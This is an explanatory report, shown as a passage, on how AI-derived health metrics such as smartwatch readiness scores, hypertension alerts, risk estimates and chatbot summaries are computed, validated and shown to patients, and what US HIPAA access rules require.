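# Showing Patients AI-Derived Health Metrics: How Much Detail to Show and Who Decides

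## What an AI-derived health metric is

An AI-derived health metric is a value, score, category, alert or risk estimate that a trained model computes from a person's health data. The data may come from a watch, a scanner, a blood test or years of medical notes. Patients now see these metrics directly on a watch face, in a chatbot or in a patient portal (the website or app where people read their own medical records). Doctors, hospitals, companies and lawmakers disagree about how much of this information patients should see, in what form, and who should decide.

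Part of the difficulty is that a metric can be several steps removed from the body it describes. Raw data are what the sensor, scanner or laboratory recorded before a model interpreted it. At each step between the raw data and the few words a patient reads, some information is lost and something else is added, often a judgement by the company that built the product. A smartwatch is a good example because most of its steps are easy to follow.

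### From a flash of light to a sentence

In September 2026 Apple (2026) announced a readiness score for its newest watches. Each day the wearer sees a number between 0 and 10 and, next to it, one of four short pieces of advice: "Recover", "Pace Yourself", "Ready" or "Go For It".

To produce the score, green lamps on the back of the watch shine into the skin, and a detector measures how much light comes back. Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the small vessels, and the blood absorbs some of the light, so the signal rises and falls with the pulse. This technique is called photoplethysmography (PPG). The resulting trace resembles the pressure wave in an artery, but, as Jamieson, Chico and colleagues point out in *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (2025), it has no units, so a doctor cannot look up a normal value for it. The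 trace also doesn't record the heart's electrical activity, unlike an electrocardiogram (ECG), which remains the reference for heart rhythm. Factors unrelated to the heart also affect the trace. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) list movement, poor contact between sensor and skin, the tone of the blood vessels and the optical properties of the skin in *Accuracy of Photoplethysmography-Derived Pulse Rate Variability Compared with Electrocardiography-Derived Heart Rate Variability*.

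Software then finds the same point on each pulse wave and measures the time to the next one. This produces a list of intervals, each about 800 milliseconds long in a person whose heart beats 75 times a minute. The list leaves out the shape of the wave, which other algorithms use to estimate breathing rate and blood oxygen. The measurement relies on the assumption that the time between two pulses at the wrist equals the time between two heartbeats. The two are nearly equal, but the time a pulse takes to travel down the arm varies, so Xu and colleagues use the term "pulse rate variability" where most watch makers use "heart rate variability". Davis-Wilson, Hegarty-Craver and colleagues (2025) warn in *Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch* that loose wearing habits and weak signals leave gaps in the data, which can degrade whatever an algorithm calculates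 next.

Heart rate variability (HRV) summarizes the list in one figure for how much the intervals differ. The two common formulas, SDNN and RMSSD, can give different results. SDNN is the standard deviation of the intervals. If a watch records intervals of 800, 850, 790, 860 and 800 milliseconds, SDNN is about 32 milliseconds. RMSSD uses the changes from each interval to the next, here 50, −60, 70 and −60. It is the square root of the average of their squares, about 60 milliseconds. If the same intervals ran from shortest to longest, SDNN would still be 32, but RMSSD would fall to 26. The order of the beats therefore strongly affects RMSSD but not SDNN. Nobody can recover the individual beats from either figure.

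Michalak, an engineer at a company that sells health-data software, adds in *Apple Watch Series 12 and iOS 27* (2026) that RMSSD mainly reflects the branch of the nervous system that governs rest, whereas SDNN reflects variation from every source and depends heavily on recording length. Apple's new watches display two figures, "Recovery HRV" and "overall HRV". These look a lot like RMSSD and SDNN, but Apple has not confirmed that they are.

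This step adds a comparison, which in Apple's case is between the overnight Recovery HRV and the wearer's own baseline, because 40 milliseconds may be ordinary for one person and a sharp drop for another. Baselines can also mislead. The new watches measure HRV up to 24 times more often than before, and Michalak expects some people's baselines to move when they upgrade, even though nothing in their bodies has changed.

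The formulas for SDNN and RMSSD need no trained model. The readiness score, by contrast, is a composite, one number that combines several measurements by a formula. Apple lists recent activity, vital signs and a sleep score among its inputs. The company developed the algorithm with exercise scientists and physicians on its staff, using data from its Heart and Movement Study, but has not published the formula. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much weight HRV gets relative to poor sleep, or whether a trained model or a group of people set the weights. Strictly, a score with hand-set weights would not be an AI-derived metric, but the wearer cannot tell the two apart, and the choices about what to show her are the same.

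A composite score doesn't show its cause, so a sleepless night and a hard race can both produce a 5. Apple's watch restores some of this information by highlighting the factors behind the score and letting the wearer tap for more detail. Designers call this layered disclosure: a short result comes first, and anyone who wants more can open further detail, in principle down to the raw data. The score also reflects its maker's judgment about which measurements matter, and makers revise that judgment. Google rewrote the readiness score for its own watches, removing physical activity and adding resting heart rate. After an update like that, a person's score could change even if their habits and heartbeat had not.

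The score is then turned into a recommendation. Apple's announcement gives no cut-offs for its four recommendations, but Garmin's *Training Readiness* (2025), a manual page for a similar score out of 100, does. A score of 49 gets the message "Time to slow down", while scores from 50 to 74 get "Good to go", so a one-point difference can reverse the advice. The category also adds an instruction to what was only a description. Whether a tired runner should train today depends partly on things that no pulse sensor records, such as a race on Sunday or a promise to a friend. On the day of the launch, Cult of Mac's *Are Apple Watch's new readiness and Health Age metrics scientific?* raised the worry that the screen may read "go for it" when the wearer does not feel up to it.

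The last step is a written interpretation of the data. Apple plans to provide one through a redesigned Health app, whose Insights tab will summarise heart, sleep and readiness data and update the text through the day. The app was still in testing in early November. Many people will use a general chatbot anyway, and since July 2026 ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to connect their watch data and medical records to it. According to Michalak, other companies' apps can read the heart rate, HRV and sleep data but not the readiness score, and OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* likewise warns that "some proprietary scores may not transfer". The chatbot therefore builds its own interpretation from the underlying measurements, so someone could see "Go For It" on her watch and a recommendation to rest on her phone, both based on the same night's data.

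An AI summary is plain-language text about a person's results, written by a language model. It usually omits the scale and uncertainty of the underlying numbers, and often makes it unclear which measurement led to which piece of advice. But it can add context that no watch score contains. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) shows the chatbot recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner based on recent activity and a missed workout. The chatbot can also use medications, lab results and any goals the user mentions. The summary can also introduce mistakes in fluent prose. OpenAI acknowledges this and urges users to check important details against the original source.

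### Scores, alerts, risk estimates and summaries

A wearable score such as readiness appears every day whether or not anything is wrong. Some scores also use data that the wearable doesn't collect. Apple's planned Health Age compares a user's measurements with their actual age, and the user can add blood sugar and cholesterol lab results to the calculation.

An alert appears only when a model's output crosses a threshold. Apple released hypertension notifications, which warn of possible high blood pressure, for its watches in October 2025. Wearers see no number or trend, only a notification if there is one. They may take the lack of a notification as good news even when the watch was charging all week instead of being worn.

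Risk estimates differ again because they concern something nobody has yet observed. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of software that searches electronic health records for people who might benefit from PrEP, the drugs that prevent HIV infection. A patient who came in about a sore knee could have such an estimate in her file without having asked for it, and it touches on parts of her life she may never have discussed with this doctor. Models that analyze scans can also produce such estimates. One person's outcome cannot prove an estimate right or wrong, since a 10% risk means that about ten in a hundred people with similar data will turn out to have the condition.

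People increasingly receive measurements through AI summaries, which are not themselves measurements. In ChatGPT's health tab, for example, a user can select a lab result and get an explanation of what it means and how it has changed, without typing a question.

Makers often label these products as not intended for medical use. Apple states in a footnote to its announcement that its Vitals app is for "wellness purposes only", and OpenAI rules out diagnosis and treatment as intended uses on its help page. It seems doubtful that these labels determine how people use the output. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, and the first example it lists is understanding a lab result.

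### Disclosing the AI and showing its output

Most ethical and legal writing on patients and medical AI concerns whether clinicians must tell patients that they used it. This report concerns a separate question, whether patients should see what the AI found. Cohen's HIV example shows how easily the two questions can be confused. He asks whether a doctor who recommends PrEP partly because of the software has to say so. If she does, the patient learns that software influenced the recommendation, but not how high it rated his risk or why.

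Both debates draw on two ideas from medical ethics, autonomy and informed consent. Autonomy is a person's capacity and right to make decisions about their own body and care for their own reasons. Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to a test or treatment after a clinician has explained what the patient needs to know and the patient has understood it. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, uses "disclosure thesis" for the common view that clinicians must tell patients when they use machine learning. He identifies four arguments for it, based on risk, rights, materiality (whether the fact would matter to the patient's decision) and autonomy, and disputes them all. Even if he is right, a doctor with no duty to mention the software might still have good reason to share a finding from it that would change what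 the patient chooses.

Patients' opinions about disclosure need the same care, because someone who does not care which software read his scan may care a great deal about what it found. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one man in a focus group compared his physician to a plumber, whose tools were no concern of his: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another patient wanted to be told, so that he would know AI had influenced the physician's opinion. Both men were talking about disclosing the use of the tool, not its findings.

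New rules also mostly address the use of AI rather than its findings. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026), a review, cites the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required disclosure when a patient deals directly with an AI system, and an Italian law that requires it whenever AI plays a part in care. In the United States, several health systems have begun adding a passage about AI to their imaging consent forms, according to *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* (2026). A patient can sign such a form without learning that the software marked a shadow on her scan.

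The two questions overlap when a patient is shown an AI output. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) treats this as one reason to disclose the AI behind the output. Its examples include patient-specific risk estimates and chatbots, which it contrasts with software that only corrects the grammar of text a clinician has approved. This seems right, since anyone who shows a patient a computed risk should say where it came from. But a clinician can also disclose that AI was used without showing the patient its output.

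### Who controls what the patient sees

The maker's choices come first and are the hardest to notice. The maker decides what goes into a score, what thresholds trigger an alert and which data leave the device. Apple's watches can stream the pulse trace, but *Accessing SensorKit Data*, a guide for researchers, explains that Apple limits this class of sensor data to research and reviews each study separately. An ordinary health app therefore cannot use that route to show wearers their raw signal. A maker can also withdraw a whole display. In October 2026, Apple removed the redesigned Health app from a test version of its software without explanation, then restored it in the next one, as Mangalam reported in *Apple's redesigned Health app returns in iOS 27.3 beta* (2026).

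Regulators decide which functions a company may sell as medical ones. Jamieson and colleagues report that by 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared features that detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, on watches from Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Withings. Most other wearable measurements come from proprietary algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect.

In a hospital, the maker of a metric has less control over what patients see. The hospital chooses the models, writes the consent forms and configures the patient portal, within the law. A clinician may then see a risk estimate and must decide whether to mention it to the patient.

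Patients do have control, but it usually comes last and depends on default settings. When OpenAI launched its health feature in July 2026, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected records in an answer. By late November, OpenAI's help page listed the default as "Allow low-risk actions", a general setting for all connected services. Users who find this setting can tighten it. A parent may be able to turn Health off on a teenager's linked account, which disconnects the records and deletes the synced data but leaves the old conversations.

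## Checking whether a metric is fit to show

Whoever controls the display, someone should check a metric before patients see it. The checks are whether it measures what its name suggests, whether it gives consistent results when repeated, how often its alerts are right, whether patients can act on it, and whether seeing it helps or harms them. Doing them in this order saves work, since there is little point in studying how patients react to a score that changes every time they ask for it.

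### Does it measure what its name suggests?

Altini's *Making Sense of Wearables Data* distinguishes measurements, estimates and what he calls "made-up scores". A sensor records measurements directly, such as resting pulse rate. Software produces estimates, such as sleep stages, which a watch lacks the sensors to measure directly. Made-up scores, such as readiness, mix the body's signals with the person's behavior.

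Researchers can check a measurement or an estimate against a better instrument. For sleep, the reference is polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. A watch records none of these and infers sleep from movement and pulse. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* reports that wearables commonly recognize 95% or more of the time a person spends asleep. For individual sleep stages, they recognize only 50% to 86%, and they tend to count some wakefulness as light sleep. There is therefore decent evidence for telling a patient "you slept about seven hours" but much less for "you had 48 minutes of deep sleep."

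Nobody can run that comparison for readiness, because no instrument measures readiness. Polar, which makes sports watches, acknowledges that there is no gold standard for assessing recovery. In early 2025, ten large manufacturers offered 14 composite scores for readiness, recovery and the like, 12 of which used heart rate variability. None published its formula, and few offered evidence that the finished score tracks anything. *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training*, a 2026 review, likewise reports that the weights in commercial scores are largely undisclosed and that little independent validation exists.

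Some makers have published support for parts of a score, such as its sleep detection, but this doesn't validate the score as a whole. *Personalized Machine Learning Intervention to Improve Sleep Quality Using Wearable Technology* describes a trial planned in Mexico City that uses Samsung's sleep score as its main outcome because users see that number and try to improve it. The paper acknowledges that no sleep laboratory study had validated the composite. The choice is fair for a study of behavior, but a rise in the score might only mean that people had learned to raise it without sleeping better. The researchers also planned to ask participants how well they slept, which gives them something to check the score against.

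A composite can still earn some trust by predicting an outcome that people care about, such as tomorrow's race time, an illness or how the wearer feels. But *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables* reports a mismatch between how wearers rate their wellbeing and their heart rate variability, which weighs heavily in readiness scores. The sensor may be picking up strain that the wearer hasn't noticed yet. To test this, researchers would need a later measure that depends on neither the sensor nor the wearer's rating. Readers of a maker's validation study can use *The WEAR-BOT checklist* (Carrier, Bunn and colleagues, 2026) to judge its risk of bias.

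### Does it give the same answer twice?

Device makers use the same name for different quantities. Fitbit calculates heart rate variability from the longest sleep of more than three hours, Polar from a four-hour window that starts half an hour after the wearer falls asleep, and Whoop mostly from the last stretch of deep sleep. Someone wearing all three would get three figures for the same night.

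A single product can change too. Whoop's sleep score used to compare the sleep a person got with the sleep that person needed. *Linking Attainment of Wearable-Derived Sleep and Physical Activity Recommendations with Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* reports that a revision in April 2025 added consistency, efficiency and stress, so a 78 from March and a 78 from May aren't comparable. Apple's readiness score is designed to change during the day, unlike Google's morning score, according to Android Authority's *Apple's new watches borrow one of Fitbit and Oura's smartest health features* (2026). Anyone testing its repeatability has to take readings at the same time of day.

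The useful measure is a metric's typical error, which is how much its readings vary when nothing about the person has changed. A tester takes pairs of readings under the same conditions, finds the standard deviation of the differences, and divides it by the square root of two. Suppose a score out of 100 has a typical error of 4 points. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of about 5.7, and only a change of 11 points or more is unlikely to be noise. Garmin's advice changes from "Time to slow down" to "Good to go" at 50. With that typical error, a runner whose true level is a steady 52 would get the wrong message on about a quarter of mornings. *Nutritional Strategies for Recovery–Adaptation Coupling After Exercise*, a 2026 review, drops the green, amber and red categories from its monitoring scheme because of this problem. It advises athletes to repeat uncertain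 readings and not to judge readiness from a single reading.

Chatbots can fail this check more obviously. In *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from the Washington Post), the columnist asked ChatGPT to grade his heart health and got an F. The grade rose to a D when he connected his medical records, and it varied between F and B when he kept repeating the question. Grades from Anthropic's Claude ranged from C to B-. His doctor put him at very low risk of a heart attack.

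Some of the problems came from the data. ChatGPT relied on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise, which a laboratory measures with a treadmill and a mask. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates are low by an average of 13%. The columnist's resting heart rate also jumped whenever he bought a new watch, and the chatbot treated the jumps as changes in his heart. The chatbot also made errors of its own. It lost track of his age and gender between conversations and sometimes failed to use blood tests it had access to. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the swings, but said ChatGPT might weigh the sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next.

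Only one man ran this test, on a version open only to a waiting list, months before the public launch, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would grade him. The method is still worth copying. A hospital or company can ask the same question ten times in fresh conversations, and if the grade changes, it shouldn't show a grade. Both chatbots declined to estimate the age at which he would die, and they could have declined to grade his heart too.

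### How often is an alert right?

Two figures describe an alert. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get the alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't. Neither tells a worried wearer how likely she is to have the condition now that the alert has arrived. That is the positive predictive value, the share of people flagged who have the condition, and it also depends on how common the condition is among the users:

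Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is among users, even when the software is the same. Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 92%. If 300 of 1,000 users have the condition, the alert correctly flags 120 of them and wrongly flags 56 of the other 700, so about 68% of alerts are correct. If only 50 have the condition, it correctly flags 20 of them and wrongly flags 76 of the other 950, so about 21% are correct.

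Apple's hypertension notification has similar figures. The watch records a 60-second pulse trace about every two hours while the wearer sits still. A neural network extracts features from the trace, simpler models turn them into risk scores, and the software compares the 30-day average score with a threshold. For its validation paper, Apple (2025) gave more than 2,000 people with no hypertension diagnosis a watch and a home blood pressure cuff for a month. Of the 1,863 who produced enough data, 585 had hypertension, and the watch flagged 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It sent no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 others, a specificity of 92.3%. Of the 340 people flagged in this sample, 241 (71%) had hypertension.

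The watch caught 54% of people with stage 2 hypertension, the more severe form, but only 30% of those with stage 1. Of the 99 people it flagged wrongly, 53 had blood pressure above normal but below the cut-off for hypertension, so a cuff reading might have been useful to them anyway. Apple set the threshold to keep false alerts rare, knowing the watch would miss more people as a result.

Nearly a third of the study's participants had hypertension, which isn't true of every group of watch owners. The University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) describes how researchers there and at the University of Pennsylvania applied Apple's figures to a national survey of American adults with no known high blood pressure.

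| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

MedTech Dive reports that, across all users, about 69% of those who get an alert have hypertension and about 79% of those who don't get one don't have it. As the last column of the table shows, a 65-year-old who gets no alert still has about a one in three chance of having hypertension.

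*Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives two numbers that let a clinician estimate one patient's chance of hypertension. An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by 5.35, and the absence of an alert multiplies them by 0.64. For a patient with a 45% chance before the alert, the odds are 45 to 55, or 0.82. Multiplying by 5.35 gives odds of 4.4, which is a probability of 81%.

The researchers used the same sensitivity and specificity for everyone in the table, but Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60, so the figures for that group are less accurate than they look. Apple's study also covered only one 30-day window, and the watch starts a new one every month. If the windows were independent, 62% of healthy wearers would get at least one false alert within a year. The windows are surely not independent, because a person's blood vessels produce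 similar traces each month, so the real figure lies between 8% and 62%.

The number of people alerted also matters. Folmsbee, in *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, imagines 10 million users, of whom 20% have hypertension. The watch would correctly alert 820,000 people, miss 1.18 million and falsely alert 640,000. Folmsbee, who works in primary care, argues that better accuracy wouldn't change much, because about 1.46 million people would still be competing for scarce appointments. That is a good objection to sending everyone straight to a doctor, but it is weaker here because this alert sends people to a home cuff first. A week of normal readings should keep many of the 640,000 people falsely alerted from needing an appointment.

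The value can be low for irregular heart rhythm alerts. In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, researchers gave Apple Watches to 6,765 adults in Michigan and followed up 86 who received an irregular-rhythm notification in 2019. Of the 59 who sent in an electrocardiogram from the watch, 52 had a normal rhythm. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes, so a later normal recording doesn't prove the alert wrong, but the team could confirm only a handful of cases.

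### Can the patient do anything about it?

Whether 47% is good enough depends on the next step. After a hypertension alert, the patient takes blood pressure readings at home with a cuff for a week, which is cheap and safe, and effective treatment exists for those who need it. A figure of 47% would be far too low if the next step were putting a catheter in an artery.

Paul Scherz, a theologian who began his career in genetics, proposes a stricter rule in Catholic Health World's *What are the risks of knowing more about risk?* (2025). Under this rule, which he borrows from genetic testing, people should be tested only when the result is "highly predictive and leads to effective action." He worries that people who considered themselves healthy will live "under a cloud of anxiety" about dangers nobody can reduce. He also wants clinicians to use risk scores to find and treat only people at high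 or very high risk, who have the most to gain.

The rule seems right for outputs that patients haven't asked for, because a company that sends an alert to millions of smartwatch users can't first find out who wants it. In a consultation the rule is too strict. A patient may want to know about an untreatable disease so that she can plan her life, and a clinician can ask her whether she does.

The action a metric recommends also has to work in practice. Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, describes taking his wearable data to several doctor and emergency room appointments. The doctors, nurses and paramedics all told him that such devices weren't very reliable, and ran their own tests. He concedes that the data prompted him to get checked, though the tests found nothing wrong. He also discusses Google's monthly blood pressure report, a wellness product that no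 regulator has cleared as a medical one. If a metric's only advice is "see your doctor", its maker should find out what doctors do with it.

### Does seeing it help?

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from coronary calcium, deposits in the heart's arteries that indicate a higher risk of a heart attack. Chest CT scans taken for other reasons often show it, but doctors often overlook it. In the NOTIFY-1 trial, Stanford researchers ran an algorithm over such scans from 2014 to 2019 to find people with calcium who had no known artery disease and had never been prescribed a statin, the standard cholesterol-lowering drug. A radiologist confirmed 173 of the algorithm's 194 findings (89%).

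The researchers randomly assigned those 173 patients to two groups. In one group, the patient and the primary care clinician both received a notice with an image of the calcium in the patient's arteries and the guideline advice on statins. The other group received usual care. Six months later, 44 of the 86 notified patients (51%) had a statin prescription, compared with 6 of 87 (7%) in the other group. The notified patients also had more tests for coronary disease (13 compared with 2).

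This is a large effect, but we can't tell how much of it came from telling the patient, because the clinician found out at the same time. A newer trial, AI INFORM, helps a little because it notified only clinicians. It randomly assigned 660 patients either to usual care or to have a notice sent to their clinicians. In July, Hall (2026), in *SCCT*, reported its results from one Boston hospital. After six months, 43% of patients in the notified group had started or stepped up cholesterol treatment, compared with 10% under usual care. After a year, the figures were 63% and 19%. LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the notified group and 4 mg/dL under usual care, which suggests that patients were taking the pills. Follow-up heart scans were no more common in the notified group. The company that makes the algorithm helped fund the work. Nine patients died in the notified group and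 two in the other, mostly from causes unrelated to the heart. Those numbers are too small to blame on the notices, but larger trials should keep tracking deaths.

Telling both patients and clinicians therefore raised treatment by 44 percentage points at six months, and telling clinicians alone raised it by 32. The 12-point difference may not come from telling patients, because the two trials had different hospitals, patients and outcomes, and AI INFORM counted several drugs besides statins. To separate the effects, a trial would need one group in which only the clinician gets the notice and another in which both do. The next large trial won't isolate the effect of telling patients, because patients and clinicians will again get the notice together. BiotechHunter's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* lists it as planned for 40,000 people and due to finish in 2032.

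More prescriptions don't necessarily mean fewer heart attacks. *Coronary artery calcium score*, a 2026 review, found no published randomized trial with heart attacks or deaths as its outcome. One such trial, CorCal Outcomes, has since reported, according to AlphaGalileo's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium*. It compared statin decisions guided by a calcium scan with decisions guided by ordinary risk factors and found no difference in major cardiovascular events. Events were rarer than the investigators expected, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The comparison group also received a careful risk assessment, while many patients whose calcium is found incidentally get none.

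### Does seeing it hurt?

Sleep gives the cleanest experiments because researchers can invent the score. In one, 63 people with insomnia wore a sleep tracker and received made-up feedback. By evening, the 32 who were told they had slept badly felt less alert than the 31 who were told they had slept well, by 0.79 standard deviations, a large gap for an experiment of this kind. They also felt sleepier, but the two groups did about equally well on a test of reaction and attention. Because everyone received feedback, the experiment can't show whether the bad news made people feel worse or the good news made them feel better.

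In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder got a different result with 54 healthy sleepers. Some received a false poor score and others a false good one, and the two groups didn't differ in how much their minds raced at bedtime or in the sleep they recorded in their diaries over the following week. The results are compatible because Robson and colleagues gave one score to people with no sleep problem and looked at their nights, whereas the insomnia experiment looked at the following day. A person who already sleeps badly probably has more reason to believe a bad score, and a real tracker gives a new score every morning.

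Clinicians use the word orthosomnia for an unhealthy preoccupation with achieving perfect sleep, often as a tracker defines it. According to *Orthosomnia* (Pham, 2026), the likely mechanism is that falling asleep depends on not trying too hard, so a person who monitors her sleep and works to improve it may make it worse. It is unclear how many people this happens to. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* points out that earlier studies mostly used unvalidated questions.

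Surveys suggest that a minority of users believe sleep trackers worsen their sleep. *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions* reports that 44% of Canadian users of sleep wearables thought the device had improved their sleep, 48% noticed no effect and 4.5% thought it had made their sleep worse. These are users' own impressions, and the survey may have missed people who gave up on their trackers. Trials show a more modest benefit. *Effectiveness of Wearable Digital Therapeutics in Improving Sleep Outcomes* combined 16 trials with 910 participants and found small gains in measures such as time taken to fall asleep, but no significant improvement in the overall severity of insomnia.

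The stakes are higher for heart rhythm metrics because the worry is about stroke. In the Michigan study, 32 of the 76 people assessed after an alert (42%) reported anxiety about it. Most of those who sent a recording had a normal rhythm. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* compared wearable users with matched non-users among 16,320 people who already had atrial fibrillation. Over 90 days, the users had about the same pulse rates but used more health care, particularly ablations, which destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the faulty rhythm. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, and people who buy a watch may be more likely to seek treatment. Some of the extra ablations may also have helped patients.

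Other patients describe the opposite experience. One participant in *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making* said the watch "confirmed what my symptoms were already telling me" and used it to cut back on alcohol and caffeine. In interviews for *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, people felt safer after a normal reading and anxious after an abnormal one. An average over such a group can hide both reactions, so a finding of no effect on anxiety needs careful interpretation. The best such finding is probably from ROBINSCA, which randomly assigned 43,447 people to heart screening by calcium scan or by ordinary risk factors. The scan caused no more clinically relevant anxiety, and the people who had it were more likely to be taking their medication 14 months later. However, they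 had a planned test with follow-up, unlike people who get an unexpected alert from a watch.

### What to monitor after release

A metric can pass every check in a trial and still cause problems once millions of people have it, so whoever releases it should decide beforehand which outcomes to count.

**Anxiety.** Ji and Wang (2026), in *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction*, found almost no direct research on how women react when software labels their pregnancy high-risk. They distinguish distress caused by the label from distress caused by the extra visits and scans that follow, which can feel like proof that something is wrong. They suggest including short, validated anxiety questionnaires in the rollout. A hospital can introduce the metric in one clinic after another, in random order, and use the clinics still waiting as the comparison. Without that comparison, the hospital can't tell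 whether the metric caused the anxiety or the patients were already anxious.

**Follow-up tests.** NOTIFY-1 and AI INFORM reached different results on follow-up testing with similar algorithms, so a hospital shouldn't assume its own results will match either study's. It should count the tests and record what they found, because thirteen extra scans that lead to five treatments should be judged differently from thirteen that lead to none.

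Folmsbee's worry is easy to test by recording how many calls, portal messages and visits mention the metric, and how many of the patients involved had already taken a home reading. If few had, the wording of the alert needs work before anyone changes the algorithm.

**Missed disease** is the hardest to count, because people who get no alert don't contact anyone. Apple tells users during setup that the watch won't notify everyone with hypertension, but the Utah researchers still worry that the lack of an alert will discourage some people from having their blood pressure taken. American guidelines recommend a check every year from age 40.

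Finding out how many people a metric misses requires testing people it didn't flag. Among 10,000 users aged 60 and over, 45% of whom would have hypertension by the Utah estimate, the watch would correctly alert about 1,850, wrongly alert about 420 and miss about 2,650. A health system could invite 300 of the users who got no alert to take home readings for a week, and should expect about 100 to have hypertension. If 125 did, the alert would probably be missing far more people than Apple's study suggested. Detecting a smaller drop in sensitivity would take a larger sample. The health system could also ask the same 300 people when they last had their blood pressure measured, and compare them with people of the same age who don't own a watch to see whether getting no alert had made them less likely to have it checked. It should repeat the test after any major software update, since the published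 figures describe the version Apple tested.

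## What the law requires or forbids showing

Even after a hospital or company has checked a metric, the law may limit its choice about whether patients see it. American patients can demand much of the information a hospital holds about them, including scores it would rather not share. A watch maker can break the law by showing an accurate number in the wrong way. Most of these rules predate the widespread use of AI-derived metrics, so applying them to a risk score takes some interpretation.

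### The American right of access

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives American patients a right to see and copy their health information. Its privacy rule applies to health care providers, health insurers, and the contractors that hold records for them, called business associates. A company that sells watches directly to the public usually isn't in any of these groups, so a wearer can't use HIPAA to demand health data from Apple.

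The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the HIPAA Privacy Rule, says patients have a right to access their "designated record set". This includes medical and billing records and any other records that a provider or insurer uses, "in whole or in part", to make decisions about individuals. The last category matters most for AI because it can include a score that sits outside the medical chart and that nobody meant the patient to see.

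If a doctor raises PrEP with a patient because the software in Cohen's example ranked him highly, the ranking contributed to a decision about him, and he can probably ask for it. If the hospital only adds up the rankings to work out how many PrEP appointments to fund, it is using them for business planning, which HHS places outside the record set. Either way, the patient keeps his right to the medical notes that the software used.

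Hospitals have few grounds for refusing a patient's request to see her information. They can withhold psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separately, and material compiled for a lawsuit. A clinician can also withhold information that is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety. None of these grounds covers a score that is merely confusing or inaccurate. A patient who asked could still see a metric that failed every check in the previous section, as long as someone had used it in her care.

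HHS gives hospitals 30 calendar days to respond to a patient's request for records, with one extension of up to 30 more if they explain the delay in writing. Patients don't have to give a reason, and a hospital can't withhold records over an unpaid bill. For an electronic copy, the hospital may charge a flat fee of up to $6.50 instead of calculating its costs.

The right covers only existing information. A provider doesn't have to create explanations or analyses, so a patient can't make a hospital run its model on her, calculate a margin of error or explain in writing why she scored 0.31. Laboratories don't have to interpret their results for patients either. A patient may therefore receive a number she doesn't understand. The hospital can offer to explain it, and can charge for this if she agrees to the fee beforehand.

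A laboratory that HIPAA covers must give patients the data it used to generate a report as well as the report itself. A patient whose DNA it sequenced can get the full gene variant information. Patients can also get copies of X-rays and other images, in the electronic format they ask for if the hospital can readily produce it. A woman whose hospital used AI to read her chest scan can have another radiologist or algorithm read the scan. HIPAA gives a smartwatch owner no such right to the pulse trace behind her readiness score.

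A patient could receive raw laboratory data before anyone has interpreted them. A laboratory report becomes part of the record set only when all its results are final. If the laboratory still hasn't finished after 60 days, it can meet the patient's request by providing whatever exists, including the underlying data.

### Is an AI output part of the record?

HHS last reviewed its explanation of the record set in August 2025, and the explanation doesn't mention AI. In 2022, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano argued for including AI outputs in Journal of AHIMA's *The Patterns That Every AI/ML Platform Missed*. The record set covers anything a provider uses, even in part, to make decisions about a person, and clinicians use the outputs of decision-support software to choose tests and treatments. By this reasoning, the outputs belong in the record set and patients have a right to them.

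Cordovano imagines a woman with advanced cancer whose doctor used a program that suggests treatments based on the records of more than 140 million patients. When the treatment stops working, she wants a second opinion. Unless she knows what the program recommended, she can't tell whether a second doctor who agrees with the first reached that view independently or consulted the same program. She also can't correct a mistake in the program's output if she doesn't know the output exists.

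The argument follows the wording of the rule closely and is convincing when a hospital has stored the output and a clinician has acted on it. It is weaker if either condition is not met.

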